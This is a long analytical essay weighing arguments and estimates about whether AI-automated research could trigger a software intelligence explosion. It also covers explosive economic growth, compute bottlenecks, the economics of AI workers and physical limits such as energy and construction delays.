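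Alex Tabarrok had written about how scarce geniuses are. If one worker in a thousand is a genius, the American labour force of 164 million contains only 164,000. Patel also asked what would happen with a thousand times as many. Cowen answered that IQ raises wages remarkably little. He said that very successful people are very determined and score about nine out of ten on eight or nine different traits and eleven and a half on one. Intelligence is only part of this rare combination.

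Wages are a poor guide here, because they measure what a clever person earns, while Romer's theory is about what everyone else gains from that person's ideas. The argument about bundles is more interesting, but it could support the other side. Such people are rare because the right traits seldom come together in one person, but if developers produced an AI with all of them, they could copy it. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also put great weight on the best people. For *Takeoff Forecast*, they asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median. The median answer was 6.25 times.

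Cowen accepted that AI systems will be both smart and conscientious, so his remaining argument is that even excellent workers have to deal with the rest of the world. He pointed out that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it isn't scarce. This is a serious argument about economic growth, but it applies much less to a laboratory that improves its own software on its own servers.

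Patel twice suggested that Cowen was contradicting himself. Cowen had first said that slow sectors such as government, healthcare and education would hold the economy back, and then that growth depends on its best people. These two views fit together easily enough, since the best people can matter most and still spend much of their time waiting for others. (Cowen told Patel that he was one of those people and was frustrated by all kinds of things.)

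The second charge was harder to answer. Supporters of progress studies believe that reforming institutions, such as the National Institutes of Health, which fund US medical research, could raise growth quickly. Patel asked how that could be true if billions of extra smart and conscientious workers would make hardly any difference. Cowen said that most factors have diminishing returns, and that regulation and energy would limit what the new workers could do. His position is consistent if good institutions are scarce and intelligence is already fairly plentiful, because a small improvement in institutions could then do as much as a large increase in intelligence. But he assumed that intelligence is plentiful, and the examples he gave Patel don't establish this for research.

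### The loop in software

To apply Jones's equation to AI, let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute. Suppose AI systems do all the research. When they double *A*, the laboratory can run twice as many of them on the same chips, so research effort rises in proportion to *A*. Putting that into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ − β)

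again leaving out a constant. If λ is larger than β, which means that *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps doubling at regular intervals. If *r* is below 1, the new researchers can't keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, every doubling of *A* raises its growth rate by 15 percent, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If λ = 0.8 instead, the next doubling takes about 1.15 times as long. The last column below assumes the first doubling takes three months.

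| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until software is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 1 | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 5 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinite efficiency after 23 months. That can't happen, and Scott Alexander told Patel that he and Kokotajlo expect the process to hit bottlenecks well before then.

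The table also suggests that people can overstate the importance of whether *r* is above or below 1. Even at *r* = 0.8, a three-month first doubling leads to a thousandfold improvement in five years, which would be extremely fast. If the first doubling took two years, the same improvement would take more than 11 years at *r* = 1.2. Alexander said that AI algorithms already double in efficiency about every year, so a three-month doubling assumes that AI researchers have made progress about four times as fast before the loop begins.

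Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* in five areas of software. These include SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together; linear programming, which finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed limits; and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error.

| Area | Middle estimate of *r* | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
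| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Besiroglu described these results to Patel as "a bit ambiguous", which seems fair. Four of the five middle estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges is entirely above 1. That range, for SAT solvers, has a weak basis. The team assumed that SAT algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years, as chips had, based on a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress in the field.

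Every estimate except the one for chess combines a single data point, the average rate of progress over several years, with the number of people who published papers on the subject. The chess data are much more detailed, and they show how misleading simple averages can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 2.4, three times the result of the full analysis.

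The chess estimate counts tests, which are experiments that take compute, while the other four estimates count people. In computer vision, the number of researchers and the compute they could use both multiplied from 2012 to 2022, so counting only the researchers attributes to them everything the extra compute made possible. AI researchers in a software-only explosion would have little extra compute, because the stock of chips hardly grows.

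### How much compute matters

In the April episode, Besiroglu argued that compute is a complementary input to research, which means that extra researchers achieve little without more of it. He offered several kinds of evidence:

- Traditional software has improved by roughly 30 percent a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser and cheaper chips.
- AI software kept to a similar pace until the deep learning era. It then sped up at the same time as developers began to scale up their compute.
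- New algorithms and architectures tend to come from laboratories with many GPUs (the chips used for AI) and not from universities or small institutes.
- Many of the most important recent ideas were about using hardware better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, let developers do more computation in parallel, and FlashAttention made one of its main operations run more efficiently.

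Software and hardware progress match less closely in Besiroglu's own 2024 paper with Erdil and Ho. Linear programming improved by only about 12 percent a year and chess by 55 percent, and the figure for SAT solvers matches Moore's law because the team derived it from Moore's law. Patel objected that two things can rise together without one causing the other. The laboratories with the most chips also hire many of the best researchers, so their success doesn't show whether chips or researchers matter more. FlashAttention is also an awkward example for Besiroglu, because a software explosion would need ideas like it that get more out of the same chips.

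Patel also mentioned that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complementary, either can be the bottleneck. A laboratory with a poor culture can waste its chips and lose to a better-run rival, even though the rival may itself be limited by compute. This is a good reply, but it means that it's hard to tell how much compute matters by comparing laboratories. Erdil wanted to know how many orders of magnitude software could improve on a fixed stock of chips before the shortage of compute slowed it down.

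Besiroglu said some labs have several model-training teams with different amounts of compute and staff, and he would love to see their results published. He doubted they would settle much, because no lab deliberately gives a team a thousand times the brainpower and no extra chips.

Two weeks earlier, Patel had raised the same problem in the *AI 2027* episode. Friends at the AI labs had told him that only 20 to 30 people work on the core team that finds improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Kokotajlo and Alexander that if more researchers were so valuable, OpenAI would be hiring every mathematics PhD from Harvard. Kokotajlo accepted that adding researchers in parallel brings steeply diminishing returns. In his scenario, AI agents become so numerous and fast that the limits on progress are instead compute and what he calls research taste, the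 ability to choose the right experiments and learn from them.

### One thirtieth of the compute

Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu about a survey by Kokotajlo to show that researchers can manage with less compute. According to Patel, AI researchers said they would still make a third of their normal progress with one thirtieth of their compute. He immediately restated this as saying that progress would fall by only a third with a tenth of the compute, which is a more optimistic result.

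Six AI safety researchers answered the Slack poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, on how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answer was 0.6 times the present speed, and answers ranged from 0.2 times to no slowdown. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because frontier research probably needs more compute than safety research. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22 percent of the present speed.

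These figures are easier to compare as exponents. If progress is proportional to compute raised to some power, that power is the logarithm of the fraction of progress that remains divided by the logarithm of the fraction of compute that remains.

| Figure | Compute left | Progress left | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's first account | 1/30 | 33 percent | 0.32 |
| Patel's restatement | 1/10 | 67 percent | 0.18 |
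| The Slack poll | 1/10 | 60 percent | 0.22 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's adjustment | 1/10 | 40 percent | 0.40 |
| Their extrapolation | 1/30 | 22 percent | 0.45 |

Patel's garbled version happens to be closer than his first version to what the six people said. But Kokotajlo and Lifland gave compute a larger role than either version did.

If compute has an exponent of 0.32 in research effort, researchers have the other 0.68, and only their contribution grows when the number of chips is fixed. For computer vision, *r* then falls from 1.44 to 0.98, just below the threshold. With a compute exponent of 0.45, it falls to 0.8. Even this correction is too small if compute grew faster than the number of researchers over the years the estimate covers. If compute grew three times as fast, an exponent of 0.32 would lower *r* for vision to about 0.6. An explosion therefore looks much less likely on Erdil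 and Besiroglu's own estimates if compute has even the modest role Patel gave it.

Kokotajlo and Lifland get a different answer because they use a higher *r*, about 2.3 to 4 on fixed hardware. They note that Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, had a best guess of 2 in 2022. Theirs is higher because they give more weight to improvements in how capable AI researchers are, and not only in how much compute they need. That is reasonable, since a better researcher is worth more than a second copy of a mediocre one. But the values come from guesses about how many years human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, and Kokotajlo and Lifland warn that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

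Kokotajlo and Lifland needed a figure for a thirtieth of the compute because they imagined AI researchers that work 30 times as fast as people, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of their own time. If that leaves 22 percent of the progress per working hour, research goes about seven times as fast overall. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. After a reduction because the copies would share the same blind spots, they got a speed-up of about 26. A second method, using a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies, gave 24, and they settled on 25. They set aside a third method's result, 417, as too high. That result makes the agreement between the first two methods less impressive, as does the fact that both include the same guess about research quality.

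Erdil's more basic objection to such surveys was that nobody has seen what happens when the whole industry has a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher can imagine losing most of his own compute, but he would still benefit from discoveries that others made with theirs.

### Are compute and researchers substitutes?

An exponent that stays the same however scarce compute becomes implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If the real elasticity is lower, the shortage gets worse as AI researchers multiply. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what a software-only explosion requires in each case. In the terms used here, their conditions are:

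| Elasticity between compute and researchers | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* multiplied by the researchers' share of effort above 1 |
| Below 1 | New ideas become easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas became easier to find with each improvement, human researchers would eventually set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

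They estimated the elasticity from how four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper in those years while wages rose. If a developer responds by using so much more compute that compute's share of its spending rises, that suggests compute can replace researchers. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, gave an estimate of 2.58.

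Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, because frontier models keep growing and testing whether an idea works at full scale takes bigger experiments every year. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

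This affects Patel's best reply to Besiroglu, which was that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such, and that better software makes each experiment cheaper. Besiroglu had just guessed that running a model as capable as the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. Patel is right if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. But better software also makes the largest training runs more efficient. As Whitfill and Wu point out, if the useful experiments are always close to the frontier, a laboratory gets no more of them from a given stock of chips.

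Both estimates have serious problems. The second relies on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, which was the only figure available for that split. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. They say the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has better data, but the answer changed completely when they took the size of training runs into account, which shouldn't happen if total compute is what matters. Their paper is more useful for showing what the dispute depends on than for settling it.

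An elasticity below 1 would still allow a burst of progress before research reached its ceiling. With equal weights on the two inputs, the elasticity would have to be at least about 0.82 for that ceiling to reach Kokotajlo's factor of 25. AI researchers could exceed this ceiling by learning more from each experiment, for example by using small experiments to predict full-scale results. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better at this than people, but Kokotajlo expects it to become much better. His case depends more on that than on the number of AI researchers.

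Patel asked both pairs of guests for a historical case in which people raised output quickly by multiplying only one input. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machines multiplied much faster than people. Patel offered Erdil the example of a country that needs more bombers but has run out of aluminium. Erdil thought this wasn't a fair comparison because materials are too easy to replace, and worse metals just make heavier planes that burn more fuel. He preferred the example of an army with an excellent general and only 100 soldiers. None of these examples provides a number for AI research.

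### Later work on the loop

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds detail to the model by dividing research into many tasks that are all needed, some of which only humans can do. Better software can then help by letting the same chips do more AI research or by reducing the share of tasks that need a human. When the tasks are complements, the first improvement is of limited use without the second. When Ho interviewed Trammell for Epoch AI's podcast, he gave the example that OpenAI could not speed up its research without limit by running a trillion copies of GPT-3. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it doesn't address Besiroglu's objection.

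*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes these shortages. Its model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms can make further algorithms easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Human labour, data, and the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models can all limit progress. Training compute is a limit because a laboratory whose AI researchers find a better method still has to train a model with it before those researchers become more capable, and a large training run takes time as well as chips.

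*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and is more favourable to Kokotajlo than to Besiroglu. It concludes from limited data that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, and it finds the evidence on compute mixed. A software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Tasks that are hard to automate might also matter less than they seem to. The review cites a model by Davidson and co-authors in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could lead to an explosion despite such tasks. That result doesn't support a software-only explosion, because the model lets chips improve too. Erdil himself told Patel that the feedback loop becomes much stronger once hardware and data grow along with software.

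### Has AI sped up AI research?

The same review concludes that the productivity gains from AI in AI research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though the newest systems are probably close. Jones's equation helps to explain that level. So far it has been applied to a laboratory where AI does all the research, so doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. In a laboratory that still depends on people, effort rises by less. With an *r* of 1.44, each doubling of software efficiency has to raise total research effort by at least 62 percent for progress to accelerate. With an *r* of 1, research effort has to double.

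AI companies publish other measurements. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed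 human intervention.

These figures show that AI does a rapidly growing share of the work, but they don't measure how much faster research goes. If writing code took up 40 percent of a researcher's week, an AI that did all of it instantly would make that researcher at most 1.7 times as productive. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times as fast and still expect research to go only five times as fast. Even the fivefold speed-up depends on laboratories reorganising, for instance by giving all their compute to the most promising project, checking every experiment for bugs before it runs, and stopping it as soon as the result is clear.

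Individual researchers report large time savings from AI. One told Patel in 2025 that it saved him four to eight hours a week in areas he knew well and 24 to 36 hours in areas he didn't. Erdil doubted such claims because he couldn't see research speeding up in the data. METR's time horizons have since started to double faster, as one would expect if AI were speeding up research. But developers also bought far more chips in that period, so the trend can't show how much of the improvement came from AI's contribution to research.

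*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested the quality of the work by giving agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, but the agents succeeded at engineering, which Kokotajlo expects AI to automate first, and fell short on the research judgement that his predicted intelligence explosion requires next.

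## The physical economy and the case for explosive growth after AGI

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that software alone can keep AI progress accelerating, yet they expect the economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year. Besiroglu explains why with the idea of a "horsepower explosion". Cheap mechanical power contributed a great deal to the Industrial Revolution, but a country that added only horsepower would soon have run out of uses for it. They distrust the software loop for the same reason, since it multiplies researchers but not chips. They expect explosive growth once people can multiply workers, machines, buildings, data and technology together.

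### Labour that firms can buy more of

Economists call an input accumulable if people can get more of it by spending output on it. A successful bakery can buy another oven, but it can hire another baker only by taking one from somewhere else, so the country has no more bakers than before. Labour is also the largest input. Besiroglu put its share of world output at 65 to 70 percent in an earlier podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*.

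An AI that could do people's jobs would let firms accumulate labour. A firm could spend its profits on chips, run more AI workers on them, and spend what those workers earned on more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) base their whole case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* on this change.

They think a loop like this has run before. For most of history, more food kept more people alive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Growth sped up until richer families stopped having more children. If that is right, AI would restart an old process, and steady growth of 2 or 3 percent is the exception. But the evidence is thin. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that much of the population data comes from a 1970s work that nobody has really improved on.

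The mechanism is easiest to see in a Cobb-Douglas function, the standard production function in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. With the rough elasticities that Erdil gave Patel, it is

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.6 × *K*^0.3

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital. Doubling either input alone does much less than doubling both, which raises output by 87 percent. That is a little less than double because the exponents add up to 0.9. (The missing 0.1 can stand for land and anything else that nobody can multiply.)

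Technology makes up the difference, because on Bloom's estimate of the returns to research, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. An economy that doubled its workers, machines and research effort would eventually produce about 2.3 times as much (1.87 × 1.25). If it reinvested that output in the same way, output would again grow by a larger factor than inputs, so growth would accelerate.

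In general, growth accelerates only if the exponents on the accumulable inputs plus the returns to research add up to more than 1. With AI workers, both labour and capital are accumulable. Their exponents total 0.9 and the returns to research are 0.32, so the sum is 1.22. Without AI workers, only capital is accumulable, and the sum is 0.3 + 0.32 = 0.62, far below 1. The margin with AI workers is fairly comfortable, since with the same returns to research, the combined exponents on labour and capital could fall to about 0.68 before growth stopped accelerating.

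Under this function, if workers and machines each increased by 30 percent a year, they would add about 27 percentage points to growth. For the economy to grow by 30 percent, technology would have to add the other three, roughly twice its average contribution since the Second World War. Patel asked whether his guests expected to reach a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's whole energy output) through better management. Erdil said that scaling only labour and capital, or only technology, would not be enough.

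The full case for explosive growth requires robots as well as AGI in the sense the two men used with Patel. Besiroglu told Hear This Idea that people could do around 30 percent of US jobs remotely, and that automating those jobs wouldn't be enough for many of his arguments. Explosive growth could therefore come well after the drop-in remote worker.

### How soon an AI worker pays for itself

In the April episode, Besiroglu roughly estimated how fast this growth could be. An H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, costs around $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, close to a common estimate for the human brain. If it ran software as good as a brain's, it could earn a US wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year, enough to cover its price in roughly four to seven months. Its owner could then buy another. Besiroglu took this to imply a doubling time "on the order of a year".

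The number of AI workers is what doubles this fast, and it starts very low. Erdil put Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 at the equivalent of about four million brains, while the world has roughly 3.6 billion human workers. The chips would have to double ten times to match them. Even with yearly doublings, that would take a decade, and total output would grow only modestly for much of it.

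The estimate also depends on four assumptions.

The first is the brain's computing power. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report gives 10^15 as its best guess, but his higher estimates reach 10^16. At 10^16, one worker needs ten chips, which cost $300,000 and take three to six years to earn that back. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years, so the chips might wear out first. They concede that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at current prices. But they estimate that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would cut $300,000 to about $1,200 over the 20 years to 2045, Erdil's date for AGI. His late date therefore makes his growth forecast more plausible, while AGI in 2027 might begin with workers too expensive to multiply quickly.

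Second, the software doesn't exist. Erdil estimates that the AI industry in early 2025 earned about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip, so a chip would take three years to pay for itself, before any other costs. The calculation estimates a chip's value after AGI but is no evidence about when AGI will come. Once the software did exist, each chip might well do more than one worker's work, because developers could copy the best system instead of training each worker from birth, and the copies could work day and night.

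The third assumption is that the chip is the main expense, but it also needs a server, a building and electricity. In their 2023 paper, Erdil and Besiroglu added $30,000 for three years of energy, which doubles the cost and lengthens the payback time to between seven and fourteen months. That is far more than an H100 would need, since running one at its full 700 watts for three years would use about $2,000 worth of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The electricity is therefore affordable, provided a power company can supply it. An AI worker that moves things also needs a body. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial spot-welding robot, and a robot and a chip together would take 16 to 31 months to pay for themselves.

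The fourth is that wages do not change. In the Cobb-Douglas function above, each extra worker adds less output than the one before if the number of machines and buildings stays fixed. The table starts from a wage of $75,000, the middle of Besiroglu's range, and leaves technology unchanged.

| Human and AI workers together | Payback time if other capital stays fixed | Payback time if other capital grows equally |
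|---|---|---|
| Today's number | 5 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 30 months | 8 months |
| 1,000 times | 76 months | 10 months |

This is the strongest support for the claim that everything has to grow together. If owners add only chips, AI workers soon compete with one another for the same factories and the investment stops being profitable. If they also add factories, wages hold up well and the payback time stays short.

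Besiroglu thinks there could be a period of high wages, as people work alongside much more capital and better technology. But he told Hear This Idea that in the very long run wages might fall to the cost of running an AI worker, which could be less than a person needs to live on. People could still have large incomes from owning chips, factories and data centres, but those who owned few such assets would get little of the growth.

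### What the growth models give

The payback estimate covers one chip. Erdil and Besiroglu also did the sum for a whole economy, and they made it harder for themselves by assuming no technological progress. Suppose an economy saves a fraction *s* of its output and spends it on AI workers, at a cost of *c* dollars each, and on other capital. In their model it grows by more than 30 percent a year if

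*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

With the brain at 10^15 operations a second, they put *c* at about $15,000. The economy then has to save at least 20 percent of its output, which Western countries have done. Rearranging the condition gives the growth rate for other costs:

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth with 20 percent saving | Growth with 40 percent saving |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 150 percent | 300 percent |
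| $15,000 | 30 percent | 60 percent |
| $50,000 | 13 percent | 26 percent |
| $150,000 | 6 percent | 12 percent |

The table, like Erdil and Besiroglu's main calculation, ignores depreciation, which is hard to justify if chips last three years. If a third of chips and 5 percent of other capital wear out each year, the same model gives growth of only about 9 percent with a 20 percent saving rate, and 37 percent with a 40 percent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu note that heavy depreciation would require a saving rate of about 40 percent, which East Asian countries have managed. But ordinary Western saving rates would be enough only if chips lasted much longer or cost much less.

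They also offer an argument they consider weaker, which allows for humans to keep some tasks permanently. Automating 90 percent of tasks could produce a one-time hundredfold increase in output, even if the remaining tasks limited production to a degree they find plausible. At 30 percent growth a year, output would take about 17 and a half years to increase that much. If automation were spread over a much longer period, growth would never reach that rate.

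After reviewing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century. They called odds below 20 percent unreasonably low. They took regulation seriously but thought it unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They also warned that they were applying growth models far outside tested conditions. Discussing the paper on Hear This Idea, Besiroglu gave higher odds, about three in four, assuming AI can replace most human workers.

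Epoch AI released a fuller model in March 2025, a month before the episode with Patel. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, connect three parts in a loop:

1. Investment buys chips and research, which increase effective compute, the amount of computation after allowing for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, with more digital workers on each.
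3. Automation raises output, and some of the extra output goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner decides how much to invest so that people can consume as much as possible over time. The planner can't expand arbitrarily fast, because building chips or other capital faster makes each unit more expensive.

The model can produce growth of 30 percent a year, with full automation within decades. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* called the first findings preliminary. *AI and explosive growth redux*, also from Epoch AI, reported that working with the model had made explosive growth seem possible in a wider range of scenarios. It also reported that the best level of AI investment in 2025 would be $25 trillion, which is more than a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

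The $25 trillion figure could mean that the world is investing far too little in AI, or that the model assumes too much foresight. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each stage of automation will require, while real investors may lose everything if they guess wrong. An optional part of the model adds uncertainty, which reduces large early investments. The figure is probably best taken as a measure of how valuable full automation would be to someone who was sure of getting it.

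Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, found its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running AI models controversial, but he valued it because precise assumptions give people something to argue about. *GATE* lists further gaps. The model leaves out possible shortages of training data and explicit limits on electricity and chip factories, which could lead it to overstate growth. It also omits AI's effect on research outside AI, which could lead it to understate growth. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, although AI has made slower progress with physical ones. Epoch AI has warned that the model is likely to predict poorly around and after full automation, the period Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast covers.

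Other researchers have started from established growth theory and estimated a much smaller acceleration. RAND, a US research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the second world (median 2.6), and RAND presents the comparison as an upper bound. Besiroglu and Erdil are right that growth theory allows for an explosion, but the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the numbers assumed.

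### Why inventions need factories

Patel couldn't see why so much building was necessary. He told Erdil and Besiroglu that the main difference between 1750 and today seems to be technology, and asked why AIs couldn't just invent whatever people would have invented by 2050. Erdil answered that inventing and building depend on each other.

His example was Thomas Edison's light bulb. The basic idea, that hot things glow, is simple, but Edison had to try a great many filaments to find one that lasted and turned enough of its energy into light. When he had a working bulb, around 1880, almost nobody could use it because American homes had no electricity, so he had to build power plants and lines as well. Besiroglu made a similar point about solar panels, saying that nobody 20 years ago had a sketch of the 2025 panel. Manufacturers reached it by making panels, learning from them and getting better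 materials from other industries. Erdil added that aircraft may have had to wait for better ways of smelting metal, since the idea of wings and thrust was never the hard part.

A larger economy also makes more inventions worth attempting. Besiroglu pointed out that someone developing a semiconductor needs suppliers of germanium crystals, workers to run experiments, and enough customers to cover the cost of all the failures.

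These cases are good evidence against the view that enough thinking could replace building, but weaker evidence for explosive growth. Cowen could just as well use the example of electricity, which only about half of American homes had by the mid-1920s, more than 40 years after Edison's bulb. Erdil answers that people did the inventing, wiring and construction, and that AI workers could do far more of all three at once. He thinks the world contains too much detail for anyone to work out by reasoning alone, but that a bigger economy produces more experiments and accidental discoveries.

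Patel then suggested that, as a short cut, AIs could build a city like Shenzhen, China's manufacturing centre, in the desert and fill it with robot factories that build more robot factories. That area might grow by 10,000 percent a year while businesses such as McDonald's carried on as before. Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, because hardware would multiply along with software, but he thought a desert city would be too small. Chipmaking draws on materials and parts from all over the world, and someone would have to double or triple that entire supply chain. AI developers have also relied on data that people across the economy put on the internet over about 30 years. They will probably want data from wide use in ordinary businesses to teach systems new skills.

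He accepted that the smallest self-sustaining loop could be much smaller than the world economy, but he saw no reason to build one when using existing suppliers and customers would be cheaper. He thinks people imagine an isolated AI economy because they expect governments to block AI everywhere else. He expects fast growth to begin in a few places, as it did in the Industrial Revolution, with borders that follow differences in regulation. His argument seems right about cost, but it is less convincing if a government or company cares more about control, since either might pay a great deal for a supply chain that nobody else could interrupt.

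### What China's growth can show

China is the best recent example of rapid building, with growth reaching about 15 percent in some years. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as evidence that physical capital can expand quickly. They argue that explosive growth would require only twice that rate, and that AI would help with the construction.

Erdil told Patel that the big difference is labour. Under his elasticities, capital that grows by 15 percent a year adds 4.5 percentage points of growth by itself. If the workforce also grew by 15 percent, the total would be 13.5 points without new technology. China had to get the rest of its growth from better methods and better use of its people.

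Cowen had heard the same example from Patel months before and wasn't persuaded. He first replied that China is now "in a mess", a middle-income country only slightly ahead of Mexico, and that its size is one of its problems. Patel said he was asking about the decades of fast growth, not the difficulties that followed. Cowen then mentioned how poor China had been at the start.

The second reply is much better. A poor country can copy machines and methods that richer countries have already developed, but an AI economy would have to invent its own. China also bought equipment from abroad and sold its products to richer customers, which the world as a whole can't do. So China's record shows that construction can go very fast when the designs and customers already exist. It is much weaker evidence that the leading economies could sustain twice that pace. Erdil's forecast has to rest on AI labour,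 for which China offers no precedent.

### Whether physical limits cap growth or delay it

A limit can cap how large the economy gets, cap how fast it grows, or make each round of investment take longer.

Limits on land and sunlight would end explosive growth, but they are too distant to prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much solar energy as people use. If each unit of output kept needing as much land and energy as it does today, growth of 30 percent a year would use up the land after about 16 years and the sunlight after about 26.

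Erdil and Besiroglu worry more about a limit that nobody has noticed yet. The growth rate rose about thirtyfold after the farming era before slow population growth held it back. From that single case, they calculate a naive 40 percent chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth rises another tenfold. They think the true chance is lower because they can't find a good candidate.

Cowen told Patel that energy supply was a constraint. He saw encouraging signs for nuclear power in the United States, but expected the new plants to take perhaps ten years or more and to provide just "a smidgen" of what Patel's vision would require. Besiroglu's usual reply is that energy accounts for only about 5 percent of spending, far less than labour. But that share would be a less useful guide if AI workers, which need electricity to run, did most of the world's work.

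An H100 for each of the 165 million people in the US labour force would draw about 115 gigawatts before cooling, around a quarter of the country's average electricity use. If it takes ten chips to match one human brain, the total would be more than twice the country's entire use. Better chips will need less power for the same work, but energy use per dollar of output, which Besiroglu cited as a sign of progress, has fallen by only about 30 percent in 20 years, far too slowly to offset growth of 30 percent a year.

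The time needed to build power plants and connect them to the grid matters even if there is no limit on how many people can build at once. Each round of AI workers pays for the next, so a wait before new equipment starts working slows every round. Take an economy that would double each year if all new equipment worked immediately. With a wait of *T* years, its growth rate *g*, compounded continuously, satisfies

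*g* = ln 2 × *e*^(−*gT*)

| Wait before new equipment starts working | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| 1 year | 56 percent |
| 2 years | 41 percent |
| 5 years | 25 percent |
| 10 years | 16 percent |

If everything took as long to build as Cowen expects of nuclear plants, growth would stay below 30 percent but still be far above the half a percentage point a year that he expects AI to add. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years had only a minor effect in their own model, but this simpler calculation suggests that even two years would matter. Builders can shorten the wait with equipment that is quicker to install than a nuclear plant. Some data-centre developers have put gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a grid connection.

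Memory is a less obvious constraint. Besiroglu acknowledged on Hear This Idea that the brain may have more of it than a GPU. If brain-equivalent software had to store one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, it would fill about 1,250 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. But many AI workers can share one stored model and keep only the details of their own tasks separately, so memory would raise the cost of the smallest useful installation much more than the cost of each worker. The payback estimate would fail if every worker needed a separate copy.

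The evidence from chips has so far supported his side, since limited supply has clearly not held AI hardware to 30 percent growth. He noted that production of data-centre GPUs had at least doubled each year for several years, and that Chinese electric car production had grown about as fast. Nvidia's revenue has since doubled again, though revenue depends on prices as well as the number of chips sold.

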